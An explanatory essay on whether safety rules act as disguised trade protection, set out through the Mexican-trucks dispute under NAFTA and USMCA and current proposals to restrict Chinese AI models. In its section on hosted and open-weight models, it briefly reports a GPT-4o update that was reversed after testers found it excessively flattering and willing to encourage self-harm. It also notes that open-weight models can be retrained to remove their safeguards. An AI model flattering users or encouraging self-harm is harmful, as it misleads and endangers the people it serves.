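# Safety Rules and Trade Protection: Mexican Trucks under NAFTA and Restrictions on Foreign AI

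## How a safety rule can also protect domestic producers

Governments often ban or restrict foreign products as unsafe, and foreign sellers often reply that the real aim is to protect local firms. The United States and Mexico argued about this for decades over Mexican trucks on American roads, and governments and companies are now having the same argument over foreign artificial intelligence (AI). In July 2026 the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models, and US officials began to suggest ways to restrict Chinese AI. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, responded by arguing that all models should go through the same safety tests. It called the idea that only Chinese models are too risky "a smokescreen for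 protectionism".

One rule can reduce harm and shift sales to domestic firms at the same time. Suppose a country bars trucks with worn brakes, and most of those trucks are foreign. Accidents fall, and domestic hauliers pick up the freight. Neither effect proves why legislators passed the rule. They may have wanted the freight and used safety as a pretext, but a rule meant only to prevent accidents would have had the same results. The trade lawyer Alan Sykes, in *Regulatory Consistency Requirements in International Trade* (2017), counts telling the two motives apart among the most challenging tasks for trade agreements.

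### Basic terms

A *safety condition* is a requirement that a product or supplier must meet to enter or stay on a country's market, justified by the need to prevent harm to people or security. Examples are a crash test for cars and a rule that a chatbot company must keep its users' data inside the country. A *disguised restriction* is a measure that a government justifies by safety or another public aim but that in fact shields domestic producers from foreign competition. The phrase comes from trade treaties. The food safety agreement of the World Trade Organization (WTO), for example, bars members from applying health measures in a way that amounts to "a disguised restriction on international trade".

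*National treatment* is the duty in trade law to treat foreign goods, services or suppliers no less favourably than comparable domestic ones. It bears most directly on an *origin-based rule*, which applies because of where a product or its maker comes from, whatever the product does. An *origin-neutral rule* sets the same requirement for domestic and foreign products. An origin-based rule can have a sound safety reason, because some dangers come from one place. *Regulatory Protectionism and the Law of International Trade* (Sykes 1999) gives the example of mad cow disease, which might justify a ban on British cattle alone for as long as only British herds have it. An origin-neutral rule can still be protectionist, since its burden can fall almost entirely on foreign producers.

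An *exit condition* is the stated finding or act that would end a restriction, such as five years without a case of disease in the exporting country. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between Canada, Mexico and the United States came close to requiring one for food and farm products. It forbade a government to keep a health measure "where there is no longer a scientific basis for it", but did not specify what would show this, which left suppliers without a stated finding to work towards.

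### Burdens that the aim does not require

Sykes's 1999 article defines regulatory protectionism as any cost disadvantage that a regulation places on foreign firms, either by discriminating against them or by burdening them in a way that a genuine regulatory aim does not require. The definition does not depend on motive, so a rule can be protectionist even if regulators failed to notice its effect on foreign firms.

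Some of Sykes's examples involve open discrimination, such as a drug regulator that demands more clinical trials from foreign manufacturers than from domestic ones for no health reason. Others look neutral. A transport ministry might require every new car to carry a type of airbag that only domestic factories make, although cheaper foreign airbags work just as well. Or it might send all products to one laboratory that quietly tests domestic goods first. Sykes contrasts these with a strict emissions standard for cars. Foreign makers that sell few cars in the country may pay more per car to comply because they spread the cost over fewer sales. If the standard applies to everyone and no measure less burdensome to foreign firms would clean the air as well, it is not regulatory protectionism, even though domestic firms gain from it.

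The real dispute behind the article was over beef. Europe prohibited growth hormones for its own cattle and refused beef from treated animals, which American ranchers raised in large numbers. European farmers had nothing to certify, but American exporters who wanted to sell hormone-free beef had to track which animals had received hormones, keep the carcasses apart at the packing house and document all of it. The United States called the ban protectionist, while Europe defended it as a public health measure. The WTO ruled against Europe, largely because Europe had not backed the ban with a proper risk assessment.

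AI firms also face burdens that may be unintended. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, cites European privacy law, which lets personal data flow freely only to countries whose protection the European Union has judged adequate. Fifteen countries were on the list by 2024. The law's purpose is privacy, but it puts firms elsewhere at a disadvantage because AI developers need large and varied data sets. On Sykes's definition, whether this is protectionism depends on whether a less burdensome procedure would protect privacy equally well.

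### A worked example

In a hypothetical country, foreign makers will supply any number of child car seats at $90 each. Domestic makers can produce 400 seats at $90 or less, but their costs then rise, so they supply ten more seats for each dollar added to the price. For each added dollar, five fewer parents buy a seat. Parliament first requires a crash test that costs $10 per seat for foreign and domestic makers alike. Later it requires inspections of foreign factories and charges importers $20 per seat to cover the cost.

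| | Price | Seats sold | Domestic | Imported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $90 | 1,050 | 400 | 650 |
| Crash test for everyone | $100 | 1,000 | 400 | 600 |
| Crash test plus foreign-inspection charge | $120 | 900 | 600 | 300 |

The crash test raises the price by exactly what it costs. Parents buy 50 fewer seats, and domestic makers sell what they sold before.

The inspection charge has a much larger effect. Importers now need $120 to cover their costs, so domestic makers can charge $120 too, and they can profitably make 200 seats that foreign factories could have made for less. Their profits rise by $10,000. Parents lose $19,000, which is $20 more on each of the 900 seats they still buy plus about $1,000 for the families who now go without. Parents therefore lose $9,000 more than domestic makers gain. Inspections account for $6,000 of this difference, and the other $3,000 comes from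 higher production costs and lost purchases.

If the factory inspections find nothing the crash test misses, Parliament can drop the charge without reducing safety. The price goes back to $100, imports double, parents get their $19,000 back and domestic makers lose their $10,000. The makers will probably object on safety grounds.

A tariff of $20 would have given domestic makers the same $10,000 at the same price. But the treasury would have collected the $6,000, so the country as a whole would have lost $3,000 instead of $9,000. This is Sykes's main economic point, and he makes it with a sillier example: a government requires foreign suppliers to provide, for each unit sold, an agent who sits on a flagpole for an hour and clucks like a chicken. The clucking raises the price of imports just as a tariff does, but it uses up an hour of somebody's work and leaves nothing for the treasury. He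 adds the caveat that if the cluckers earn more than they could elsewhere, part of the money is a transfer to them and the waste is smaller. (Both examples assume that foreign sellers pass on every cost. In practice they bear some of it themselves, which is why their governments complain.)

The verdict would change if some foreign factories fitted cheaper buckles after their seats had passed the crash test, and if domestic factories were already inspected at taxpayers' expense. Every number in the table would stay the same, but the foreign inspections would now prevent injuries. The remaining questions would be whether importers alone should pay for those inspections, and whether the exporting country's inspectors could do them at lower cost. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about the buckles, which sales data cannot provide.

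A flat fee can also burden small sellers more than large ones. If the crash test cost each maker $4,000, a firm selling 400 seats would pay $10 a seat, and a newcomer selling 40 would pay $100 a seat.

Regulation is a wasteful way to protect an industry, and Sykes argues that politicians left to themselves would choose tariffs, which bring in revenue. Once they have promised in a trade agreement to cap their tariffs, they are tempted to use burdensome regulation instead, so the same agreements ban it. Sykes and the economist Robert Staiger modeled this temptation formally in *International Trade and Domestic Regulation* (2009). They found that large countries may have an incentive to set discriminatory standards once agreements constrain their tariffs, and that standards can be too strict even under a ban on discrimination. Origin-neutral rules are therefore a partial safeguard at best.

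### Bootleggers and Baptists

Sykes's test is based on what a rule does, while the economist Bruce Yandle studied who supports it. In 1976 Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a US government body, to review proposed regulations. He expected to teach regulators some economics, but many already knew plenty. He was more surprised that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some feared the economists would succeed in removing them.

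Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, published in 1983 when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, bases its explanation on laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, also welcomed them because they shut legal competitors for a day. The two groups did not need to meet or agree about anything.

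Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued more firmly that durable social regulation needs both groups, one to give it a public justification and the other to put money behind it. He also pointed out that the interested party's influence shows in the details of a rule. Bootleggers back limits on legal Sunday sales but would never back limits on Sunday drinking, because they don't want people to drink less. His best case is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required costly scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, including plants that burned clean coal. Environmental groups mostly welcomed the rule. So did the producers of dirty, high-sulphur coal in the eastern states, because a plant that must buy a scrubber anyway has less reason to pay for clean coal from the west. A limit on emissions would have let each plant choose the cheaper remedy.

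The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, has applied the idea to imports. It argues that because treaties limit tariffs, domestic producers look for other forms of protection and find allies among activists who want stricter rules for their own reasons.

The theory is a weak test for protectionism because the pattern it describes accompanies nearly every regulation, good or bad. Yandle himself remarks that once one knows the pattern, bootleggers and Baptists turn up everywhere. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper that tests the theory against its author's own years in government, also finds the pattern universal. The Baptists may be right about alcohol even if bootleggers profit from the law. Still, when two versions of a rule would reduce harm equally, it is useful to check which one the domestic industry is lobbying for.

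### Hosted and open-weight models

"Foreign AI" covers two different kinds of model, and much of the confusion in the current dispute comes from treating them alike. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, and people use it over the internet through an app or a programming interface. The developer of an *open-weight model* has published its weights, the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output, so anyone can run it on their own computers.

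The provider of a hosted model receives whatever users type, and it can see misuse, block customers and change the model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outside testers found the updated model excessively flattering and willing to encourage self-harm. This control is a safeguard if one trusts the provider, but it is the danger if one fears the provider or the government it answers to. Suitable safety conditions would therefore deal with where the data goes and who can read it, and would include repeated testing, since the provider can change a model after it passes.

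With an open-weight model, the situation is nearly reversed. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes, but the developer cannot recall the weights or make anyone install a fix. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. OpenAI could withdraw its GPT-4o update, but it cannot withdraw gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had over three million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote.

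A rule about data transfers does nothing when a Chinese model runs on American hardware. *The best AI you can own is Chinese* (Ferrari, 2026) argues that the remaining risks lie in the model itself: censorship or manipulation introduced in training, weak security, and tampering with copies. Even a supporter of restrictions, writing in Just Security in August 2026, accepted that such a model sends no data to China, and based the case on the model's built-in behaviour instead. Testing is a fairly good way to check that behaviour. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, downloaded the weights of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and evaluated them on its own servers. But a test of the original file reveals little about a version that somebody has since retrained.

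A model developed in one country can also be hosted in another. Ferrari reports that Microsoft was considering running a version of DeepSeek's V4 on its own cloud. A rule against "Chinese AI" would cover both that service and DeepSeek's app, although only the app sends users' data to servers in China.

A rule that doesn't mention any country can also protect domestic producers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes a reasonable case that hosted models can have higher risk thresholds because the provider's safeguards reduce some of the risk. A government could act on that argument by requiring a stricter test for all open-weight models. The strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, while the leading American companies mostly sell hosted ones, so the test would mainly burden Chinese developers. Whether it is a disguised trade restriction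 would depend, as with the car seats, on how much harm it prevents.

### Why compare AI with trucks

The dispute over Mexican trucks is a useful comparison because it lasted for decades and went before an arbitration panel, where both sides had to argue their case. It also led to two pilot programs in which Mexican carriers drove in the United States and government auditors examined the safety data.

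The comparison between trucks and AI models doesn't hold for border enforcement. An inspector can stop a truck at the border, check its brakes and its driver's papers, and turn it back. But people can download any number of copies of a model's published weights, and a government that finds a fault in one copy has no way to block the rest.

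## The dispute over Mexican trucks, 1982 to 2026

The dispute began in 1982, when Congress stopped the government from processing applications from Canadian and Mexican trucking companies for permits to operate in the United States. Congress was concerned that the two countries were not giving American companies the same access. Kavanaugh (2013) gives this reason for the moratorium in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States Department of Transportation*, an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, and mentions no safety motive.

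The moratorium's exceptions weren't based on safety either. Some companies with older permits kept them. Others, based in Mexico but mostly American-owned, could still get authority to carry certain goods between fixed points. In *North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) Implementation*, a history of the dispute for the Congressional Research Service, Frittelli (2010) reports that about 861 companies with 1,749 trucks operated under these exceptions in 2008.

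Other Mexican carriers had to stay in the *commercial zones*, a strip near the border up to about 25 miles deep (75 in Arizona). A typical load therefore needed three trucks. One Mexican truck brought the trailer to the border, a second pulled it through customs into the zone, and an American carrier's truck took it from there. The middle leg, called drayage, pays poorly and involves hours of idling in customs lines, so the companies that do it usually buy older trucks.

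The United States agreed in NAFTA to give Mexican carriers *long-haul authority*, meaning permission to drive beyond the commercial zones, in the border states from December 1995 and in the whole country from January 2000. But in December 1995 the US Department of Transportation kept the trucks in the zones and said they would stay there until it had resolved its safety concerns.

### The evidence in the 1990s

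Those concerns had a factual basis. The usual measure of truck safety at the roadside is the *out-of-service rate*, the share of inspections that find a fault serious enough to stop the truck or driver until it is fixed. Such faults include bad brakes, a flat tire, a missing licence and too many hours at the wheel. In 1996 inspectors put 45% of the Mexican trucks they examined out of service, compared with 28% of American trucks. Mexico set no limit on driving hours, and its drivers kept no logbooks, so an American inspector had no way to tell how long a driver had been awake. Mexico also allowed trucks to weigh 17,000 pounds more than the American limit, and reportedly didn't require front brakes.

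In 1995 the United States also had few people to check the trucks and almost no border inspection stations, so a government that opened the border would have had to admit many trucks without checking that they were safe. By 2008 the US government had spent more than $500 million since 1995 on inspection stations and had hired 125 inspectors and 149 auditors and investigators. The border states had added another 349 inspectors.

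The 45% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Inspectors pick out trucks that appear faulty, so the rate for either country is higher than a random sample would give. The Mexican trucks they saw in 1996 were also mostly old drayage trucks, not the ones that would have gone to Chicago under NAFTA. Frittelli argues that long-haul customers would have screened out bad carriers on their own, since a company shipping refrigerated food or car parts loses far more from a breakdown than it saves on a cheap truck. This argument from incentives is plausible, but nobody could test it while the border was closed.

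The competition motive was just as visible. Mexican drivers earned much less than American ones, and labor unions said that Americans would lose jobs if the border opened, especially in the border states and along the main trade routes. The most persistent opponents were the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, a union that represents roughly 600,000 truck drivers in the United States and Canada, and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents small trucking businesses. In 1994, before NAFTA's first deadline, the Teamsters lost a court case challenging the United States' acceptance of Mexican medical standards for drivers.

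The facts from 1995 fit both motives, but the form of the refusal counts against the safety explanation. It covered every Mexican carrier, including any that could have passed an American inspection, and the department did not say what finding would resolve its concerns.

### The 2001 ruling and section 350

Mexico took the refusal to arbitration under NAFTA in 1998. In 2001 the panel ruled that the United States had broken the agreement by refusing to process Mexican applications, and that gaps in Mexico's own truck regulation did not excuse the refusal. The United States could still set safety requirements for Mexican carriers, and Frittelli reads the ruling as allowing requirements that American and Canadian carriers did not face. If the United States kept the border closed, Mexico could retaliate with tariffs.

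President George W. Bush's administration planned to start processing applications by the end of 2001. Congress got there first. Section 350 of the transport spending law for 2002 set conditions that the government had to meet before any Mexican truck could go beyond the commercial zones. The usual count is 22, although the Transportation Department's Inspector General, its internal auditor, counted 34 separate requirements. The main ones were:

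- The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), the US agency that regulates truck safety, had to examine each Mexican carrier before giving it even provisional authority, and had to do at least half of these examinations in Mexico.
- Carriers then had to go through 18 months of monitoring and pass a full compliance review before getting permanent authority.
- Trucks had to carry an inspection decal, valid for only 90 days, throughout the provisional period and for three years afterwards.
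- Inspectors had to verify the licence of every driver who carried hazardous materials or underwent the most thorough type of inspection, and of half of all other drivers.
- Trucks could cross only where a certified inspector was on duty, and the ten busiest crossings had to have scales that weigh trucks in motion.

These applied in addition to all the ordinary American rules on driving hours, drug tests and insurance. Section 350 was an origin-based rule, but most of its conditions dealt with something that could plausibly go wrong. American inspectors had no file on a carrier from Monterrey, so visiting its yard was a sensible way to start one. Unlike the 1995 refusal, Section 350 also listed what would end the restriction. The law suited legislators who wanted safe trucks, but it also suited any who wanted delay, because meeting the conditions would take time and money.

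Observers could separate the two motives by seeing what happened once the government met the conditions. In November 2002 Transportation Secretary Norman Mineta announced that it had met all of them and told FMCSA to act on the applications. Seven weeks later, in a suit named for the consumer group Public Citizen, a federal appeals court in California stopped the process, ruling that FMCSA first had to study the air pollution the trucks would cause. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2004. It reasoned that FMCSA had no power to keep out carriers that met the legal requirements, so a study of their exhaust could not have changed the agency's decision.

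The suit had delayed Mexican carriers by another year and a half. The alliance behind it looked much like the one Yandle described between Baptists and bootleggers, although diesel exhaust is harmful and the plaintiffs may well have cared only about that. When the next program started, the Teamsters and environmental groups sued together to stop it.

### Two pilot programs and a round of tariffs

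The two governments tried again in February 2007 with a one-year demonstration project that allowed up to 100 carriers from each country to operate throughout the other. Congress added conditions in May. The project had to satisfy the legal rules for pilot programs, the Inspector General had to review it first, and Mexico had to give American carriers "simultaneous and comparable authority". The last condition had no connection with safety and addressed the same complaint as in 1982.

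The project began in September 2007. At the border, American officials checked that every participating truck had a valid decal and that its driver had a licence and could speak English. They asked questions and required answers in English, but drivers could explain American road signs in either English or Spanish. By the end of the first year only 29 Mexican carriers had received authority, and the Transportation Department extended the project by two years to attract more.

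Congress had been trying to stop the project almost from the beginning. In December 2007 it prohibited spending "to establish" such a program. The administration replied that it had already established this one and continued the project. In March 2009 a new spending law closed the loophole and ended the project.

This step is the hardest to explain by safety. The 2007 law had required a test before any general opening, and the 2009 law took away the money for the test before it was complete. By then, Mexican trucks were failing American roadside inspections about as often as American trucks, and Mexican drivers were failing much less often than American drivers. A legislator worried about safety could still have argued that 29 carriers were too few to learn much from and that each trip in the meantime put people at some risk, but the natural remedy for a small sample is to collect more data.

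On March 19, 2009, Mexico used the right it had won in 2001 and began charging extra duties of 10% to 45% on 90 American products, including fruit, vegetables, home appliances and paper. Mexican buyers had been importing $2.4 billion of these goods. American courts later mistook the value of the goods for the tax on them, writing of $2.4 billion "in retaliatory tariffs". At those rates, the duties on that much trade would come to between $240 million and $1.08 billion.

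The tariffs were useful because none of the listed products had anything to do with trucking. Until then, the Americans with the most at stake had been truckers, who wanted the border closed. Now the closure was also costing fruit growers and appliance makers money. In December 2009, nine months after the tariffs began, Congress passed a spending law that again allowed a pilot program, provided it met the earlier conditions. When the truckers sued over that program, Mexico and a farming group, the California Agricultural Issues Forum, filed briefs supporting the government.

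Presidents Barack Obama and Felipe Calderón discussed the trucks in May 2010 without settling anything. The governments reached an agreement in 2011, and FMCSA started a second pilot program that year. Mexico halved its tariffs when the two sides signed the agreement and suspended the rest in October, after the first carrier received its permit.

In January 2015 FMCSA reported to Congress that Mexican carriers were at least as safe as American and Canadian ones, although the Inspector General had warned that the pilot included too few carriers to represent those that would follow. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx told Congress that the department would begin accepting applications in the normal way. Mexican carriers could now apply for the access that NAFTA had promised them for January 2000.

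### What the courts decided

The truckers challenged the second pilot program twice, first over its design and then over its results. In the 2013 case, OOIDA made seven arguments and the Teamsters six, and the court rejected them all. Several were about differences between American and Mexican rules. Mexican drivers could use Mexican licences, for instance, and their vision test asked them to recognize only red, while American drivers had to recognize red, yellow and green. Kavanaugh answered that Congress had itself accepted Mexican licences, and that Mexican medical standards could differ as long as they gave an equivalent level of safety overall. (Some of them were stricter than the American ones.)

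The Teamsters also argued that the plan did not provide for enough carriers to yield the statistically valid findings that federal law requires of pilot programs. Kavanaugh answered that any number of carriers could join and that the agency could not control how many did.

The court first had to decide whether the truckers' groups had suffered an injury that entitled them to sue. It found that they had, because the program exposed their members to new competitors. The government objected that the law did not protect this kind of interest. Kavanaugh disagreed, writing that Congress had weighed several interests when it authorized the program, including safety and "American truckers' economic well-being". On that reading, the 2007 law openly aimed to protect truckers' incomes as well as safety.

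The second case went to the federal appeals court in California after FMCSA issued a permit to a Mexican carrier called Trajosa. Writing for a three-judge panel in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. U.S. Department of Transportation*, Wardlaw (2017) remarked that American truckers had long fought the entry of Mexican carriers in the name of road safety, but that their "real concern appears to be preventing the increased competition".

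Critics of the trucking restrictions can fairly cite this, but it is background and not a finding. The court heard no evidence about motives, and its decision did not depend on them. The basis on which the truckers could sue is also weak evidence of motive. Like the 2013 court, this one accepted competition as their injury, but a group that sincerely feared accidents would have relied on lost business too, because it is much easier to prove. Two highway safety organizations had joined the Teamsters' suit, but the judges never examined whether those two could sue on their own, since one party with the right to sue was enough.

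The Teamsters argued that FMCSA had drawn its conclusion from too small a sample, but the court held that it could not consider the argument. The report to Congress had no legal effect by itself, so nobody could challenge it. The permit did have legal effect, but the 2007 law left the decision to the Transportation Secretary and gave judges no standard for reviewing it. The rule about statistically valid findings applied only to a program's plan, not its results.

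The truckers lost both cases, and no court ever decided whether the data showed that Mexican trucks were safe. Judges ruled in 2013 that it was too early to ask whether enough carriers would take part, and in 2017 that the law did not require that enough of them had.

### A market-share test

After failing in court, the truckers turned to the trade agreement. The United States began renegotiating NAFTA in 2017, and its replacement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), took effect in July 2020. According to International Trade Compliance Update, a legal newsletter, an annex to the agreement lets the United States limit long-haul permits for Mexican carriers when necessary to address actual or threatened "material harm" to American truckers.

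The US Code defines material harm as a significant loss in American firms' share of the market for cross-border long-haul trucking, or of a relevant part of that market. An American carrier, trade association or union can ask the US International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency, to investigate, as can the president, the US Trade Representative or the tax committees of Congress. The commission considers how much freight the Mexican carriers move, along with employment, wages, hours of service and working conditions. The law does not list safety, though the commission may consider other relevant factors. If a carrier already had its permit when the agreement took effect, the commission must also find that circumstances have changed, for example because the carrier has grown a lot. Relief is temporary, but the president can extend it by up to four years.

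FMCSA can still act against dangerous carriers under its own rules, but the new test also allows safe ones to be removed. A Mexican company with no accidents could lose its permit for winning too many customers, while the commission would have no grounds to act against a company with worn brakes and few customers. In Sykes's terms, this is a cost that discriminates against foreign firms without serving a safety aim. It is not a *disguised* restriction, however, because the law's protective purpose is explicit.

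The groups that lobbied for the test continued to cite safety. *USITC Implementing Rules for the United States Mexico Canada Agreement* (OOIDA, 2020), a joint comment with the Teamsters, cited federal figures for 2016 that put the crash rate of Mexican carriers at 2.8 times that of American ones. It also said that the two groups had worked with trade officials and Congress since 2017 to create the remedy. If the crash figure is right, it is a reason to inspect Mexican carriers more often or to suspend unsafe ones, but the remedy the groups asked for depends on lost sales. The Teamsters (2021) quoted their president, Jim Hoffa, as saying that the old rules threatened "the competitiveness and safety" of American trucking. The union called the new remedy a principal reason it supported the USMCA.

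The same statement welcomed the commission's decision, made over Mexico's objections, to measure harm within parts of the market as well as across the whole. The decision matters because there are so few Mexican carriers. In 2020 about 66 of them ran cross-border services with a little over 600 trucks, according to figures from the Mexican trucking association Canacar cited in Mahoney, *OOIDA, Teamsters call for probe of Mexican trucking industry*. OOIDA's members alone had more than 240,000 trucks. Spread over the country, 600 trucks could hardly take a noticeable share from anyone. But if a hundred of them hauled vegetables out of one Texas border town, U.S. carriers might suffer a large loss in a market defined as refrigerated freight from that town.

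It is less clear whether anyone has used the test. Mahoney's article says the two groups called for an investigation of Mexican carriers in August 2020, but OOIDA's press release shows that their letter asked the commission to adopt its procedural rules and was not a petition. When the commission issued its final rule in April 2021, the Teamsters were still urging the Transportation Department to publish a survey of Mexican permits, which they said would contain the data they needed to file petitions.

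### Visas and English tests, 2025 and 2026

Since 2025 the American government has acted mainly against drivers, through immigration and language rules. In April 2025 President Donald Trump issued an executive order on commercial drivers' English, and FMCSA made poor English a ground for taking drivers out of service for the first time in years. The rule applies to all commercial drivers but mostly affects foreign ones. The safety argument for it is reasonable, because drivers have to read warning signs and understand the police. *Inhabilita EU por idioma a choferes mexicanos* (Montañez Romero, 2026) reports that around 4,500 Mexican drivers had been ordered off the road over their English in 2026 by late September.

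Nine days after a fatal crash in Florida on August 12, 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio stopped issuing worker visas to truck drivers. His announcement, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *US Halts Visas for Truck Drivers After Fatal Florida Crash* (2025), said foreign drivers were "endangering American lives and undercutting the livelihoods of American truckers", but included no statistics on either claim. Mexico's foreign minister replied that most Mexican drivers who cross the border hold business visas, which the pause should not affect. In September 2026 Carrier Atlas, a trade website, reported that the State Department had resumed processing that year with stricter checks on licences, English and safety history. Checking a driver's safety history is a real safety condition, and it is better targeted than a ban on all applicants.

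Mexican drivers did lose their business visas in 2026, but for cabotage, which means carrying a load from one American city to another. A driver on such a visa may only bring freight into the United States and take freight back. Inspectors' citations for cabotage used to have little effect because the Transportation Department cannot revoke visas. In 2026 the department began sharing its inspection records with border officers, who now revoke the visa of a driver with a past violation when the driver next tries to cross. The Otay Mesa Chamber of Commerce's *Supply Chain Hit along the US Mexico Border* warned local businesses that officers seemed to be going back as far as three years.

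A ban on cabotage is a rule about who gets the work. A Mexican truck that may legally drive from Laredo to Dallas does not become more dangerous by picking up a load for Houston. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy was fairly open about this, saying in an interview quoted in FreightWaves' *US revokes 20,000 visas for Mexican truckers as cabotage crackdown expands* that the aim was to make sure American companies and drivers "have these jobs and these loads". The head of a Canadian trucking group told FreightWaves that the group knew of no Canadian driver who had lost a visa over cabotage. Supporters of the crackdown do connect it with safety. The American Trucking Associations, the main industry body, told Congress that keeping domestic freight for qualified operators who follow the rules "protects highway safety".

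Nobody has reliable figures for how many drivers have lost their visas. Canacar's president, Augusto Ramos Melo, said about 20,000 had lost them between April 2025 and April 2026, and attributed the figure to the American association. By September, Canacar's estimate was above 25,000. Duffy counted about 3,200 since January 2026 for cabotage alone. The border agency told reporters it had no specific enforcement data to give.

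Accounts of the cause also differ. In June, *Retiran visas a 20 mil choferes* (Noe, 2026) reported that Canacar blamed failures in English. Three weeks later, *Alerta fronteriza* (Gómez, 2026) reported that Canacar blamed Mexican companies for hiring drivers who held only tourist and business visas.

The number of Mexican carriers active in the commercial zones fell less, from 5,633 at the end of 2024 to 5,232 in May 2026, or about 7%, according to Transport Topics' *Cabotage enforcement cuts Mexican carriers in border zones*. Either most companies found other drivers or the visa estimates are too high. Bob Costello, the American association's chief economist, told the magazine that the decline would probably not bring American carriers more business, because they rarely want the drayage work and already do the long hauls. If he is right, the crackdown will protect American drivers only to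 the extent that it stops illegal domestic trips.

In September 2026 Mexican drivers blocked border crossings to protest the revocations. That July, the United States had declined to renew the USMCA at its scheduled review, so the agreement will now be reviewed every year. The agreement, including its market-share test for Mexican trucks, remains in force until 2036 unless the three governments change it.

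## What the truck pilot programs measured and what they could not show

Between 2007 and 2014 the US government ran two pilot programs that let Mexican carriers drive beyond the commercial zones under close supervision. In both, inspectors found serious faults far less often in the participants' trucks than in American ones. Government auditors accepted that result both times, but said that too few carriers had taken part to predict how later ones would perform. The participants had also been carefully screened and did most of their driving close to the border.

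The auditors calculated these out-of-service rates, as a percentage of inspections:

| Period | Carriers | Drivers | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sept. 2007 to Sept. 2008 | Project participants | 0.46 | 8.29 |
| | Mexican, commercial zones only | 1.08 | 21.60 |
| | Mexican, older long-haul permits | 3.79 | 24.23 |
| | American | 6.94 | 21.72 |
| Oct. 2011 to Oct. 2014 | Program participants | 0.2 | 8.9 |
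| | Mexican, older long-haul permits | 1.7 | 18.0 |
| | Mexican-owned, based in the US | 1.6 | 17.6 |
| | Canadian | 3.7 | 12.5 |
| | American | 5.3 | 22.0 |

### The 2007 project

FMCSA expected 100 Mexican carriers to bring 540 trucks and drive between 9 million and 18 million miles in the first year. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Status Report on NAFTA Cross-Border Trucking Demonstration Project* (2009) found that by September 2008, 29 carriers had joined with 118 trucks, and two of those carriers had left. FMCSA found no reportable crashes, but it could not calculate a crash rate because it had not measured mileage.

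Only 1,443 of the 12,516 recorded trips, or 11.5%, went beyond the commercial zone, and that figure is probably too high. Drivers for one carrier told the auditors that they left their own trucks inside the zone and drove on to their destinations in an American company's trucks. The auditors then checked satellite records for 22 of this carrier's trips that FMCSA had listed as going to Fort Worth or Houston, and the Mexican truck stayed inside the zone on all of them. If this carrier's 392 supposed long-haul trips are not counted as going beyond the zone, the share falls to 8.4%.

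The department also appointed an independent evaluation panel of former congressman Jim Kolbe, former deputy transportation secretary Mortimer Downey, and Kenneth Mead, a former Inspector General of the department. The panel reported in October 2008 that participants had performed as well as American carriers or better, but that there were too few participants to support a prediction. It also found that one carrier had let its insurance lapse and kept driving in the United States. FMCSA noticed within days and fined the company $16,700.

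When the department extended the project by two years, it did not extend the panel, so FMCSA would evaluate the rest itself. The auditors objected that the department was giving up a valuable independent assessment. Opponents could reasonably doubt FMCSA's verdict on its own project, since the agency had a treaty obligation to open the border. But Congress ended the project a little over four months after the panel reported.

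The Congressional Research Service's trip count for the same year is practically the same as the auditors', but its rates differ. Frittelli counts 1,439 long-haul trips and gives participants a vehicle rate of about 12% and a driver rate of about 0.25%. He may have used the four years before the project, for which the auditors calculated rates of 12.2% for vehicles and 0.3% for drivers at the same carriers. Both the auditors' and Frittelli's vehicle rates are well below the American rate of about 22%. Frittelli also reports that only about 80 trips all year went beyond the four border states.

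### The 2011 program

FMCSA (2011) proposed the second program to "test and demonstrate" that Mexican carriers could operate safely beyond the commercial zones. It was designed more carefully than the first. The agency calculated in advance that it would need at least 4,100 roadside inspections to detect a difference of two percentage points between Mexican and American violation rates with 90% confidence. It estimated that 46 carriers would produce that many in three years.

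Every applicant had to pass a security check and a safety audit. The carrier had to show that it tested drivers for drugs and alcohol, kept track of their hours, inspected its trucks regularly and could obtain insurance. Those that passed went through three stages:

1. For at least three months, inspectors were to examine the carrier's trucks and drivers every time they entered the United States. An advisory group, in FMCSA's *Task 11-03 Long Haul Cross Border Pilot Program Subcommittee Report* (2014), noted that inspectors had missed some.
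2. Inspectors then stopped the carrier's trucks about as often as other Mexican trucks at the border, until it had completed 18 months. During this time it had to earn a "satisfactory" rating in a full review of its safety records.
3. The carrier received a permanent permit under the program but had to keep up its 90-day inspection decals for three more years.

FMCSA also fitted the trucks with electronic monitors, which alerted inspectors when a truck approached the border and recorded miles and driving hours. The agency used them to look for illegal domestic deliveries. It investigated 35 suspicious trips and confirmed no violations.

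*FMCSA Adequately Monitored Its NAFTA Cross-Border Trucking Pilot Program* (DOT Office of Inspector General, December 2014) found that FMCSA had essentially met all 34 legal requirements. It missed one target, doing only 38% of the safety audits in Mexico instead of half, because the State Department had warned of kidnappings and murders in some of the areas. But only 15 of the 37 carriers that applied took part, short of the 46 planned, and 13 were left at the end.

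### Was the comparison with American trucks fair?

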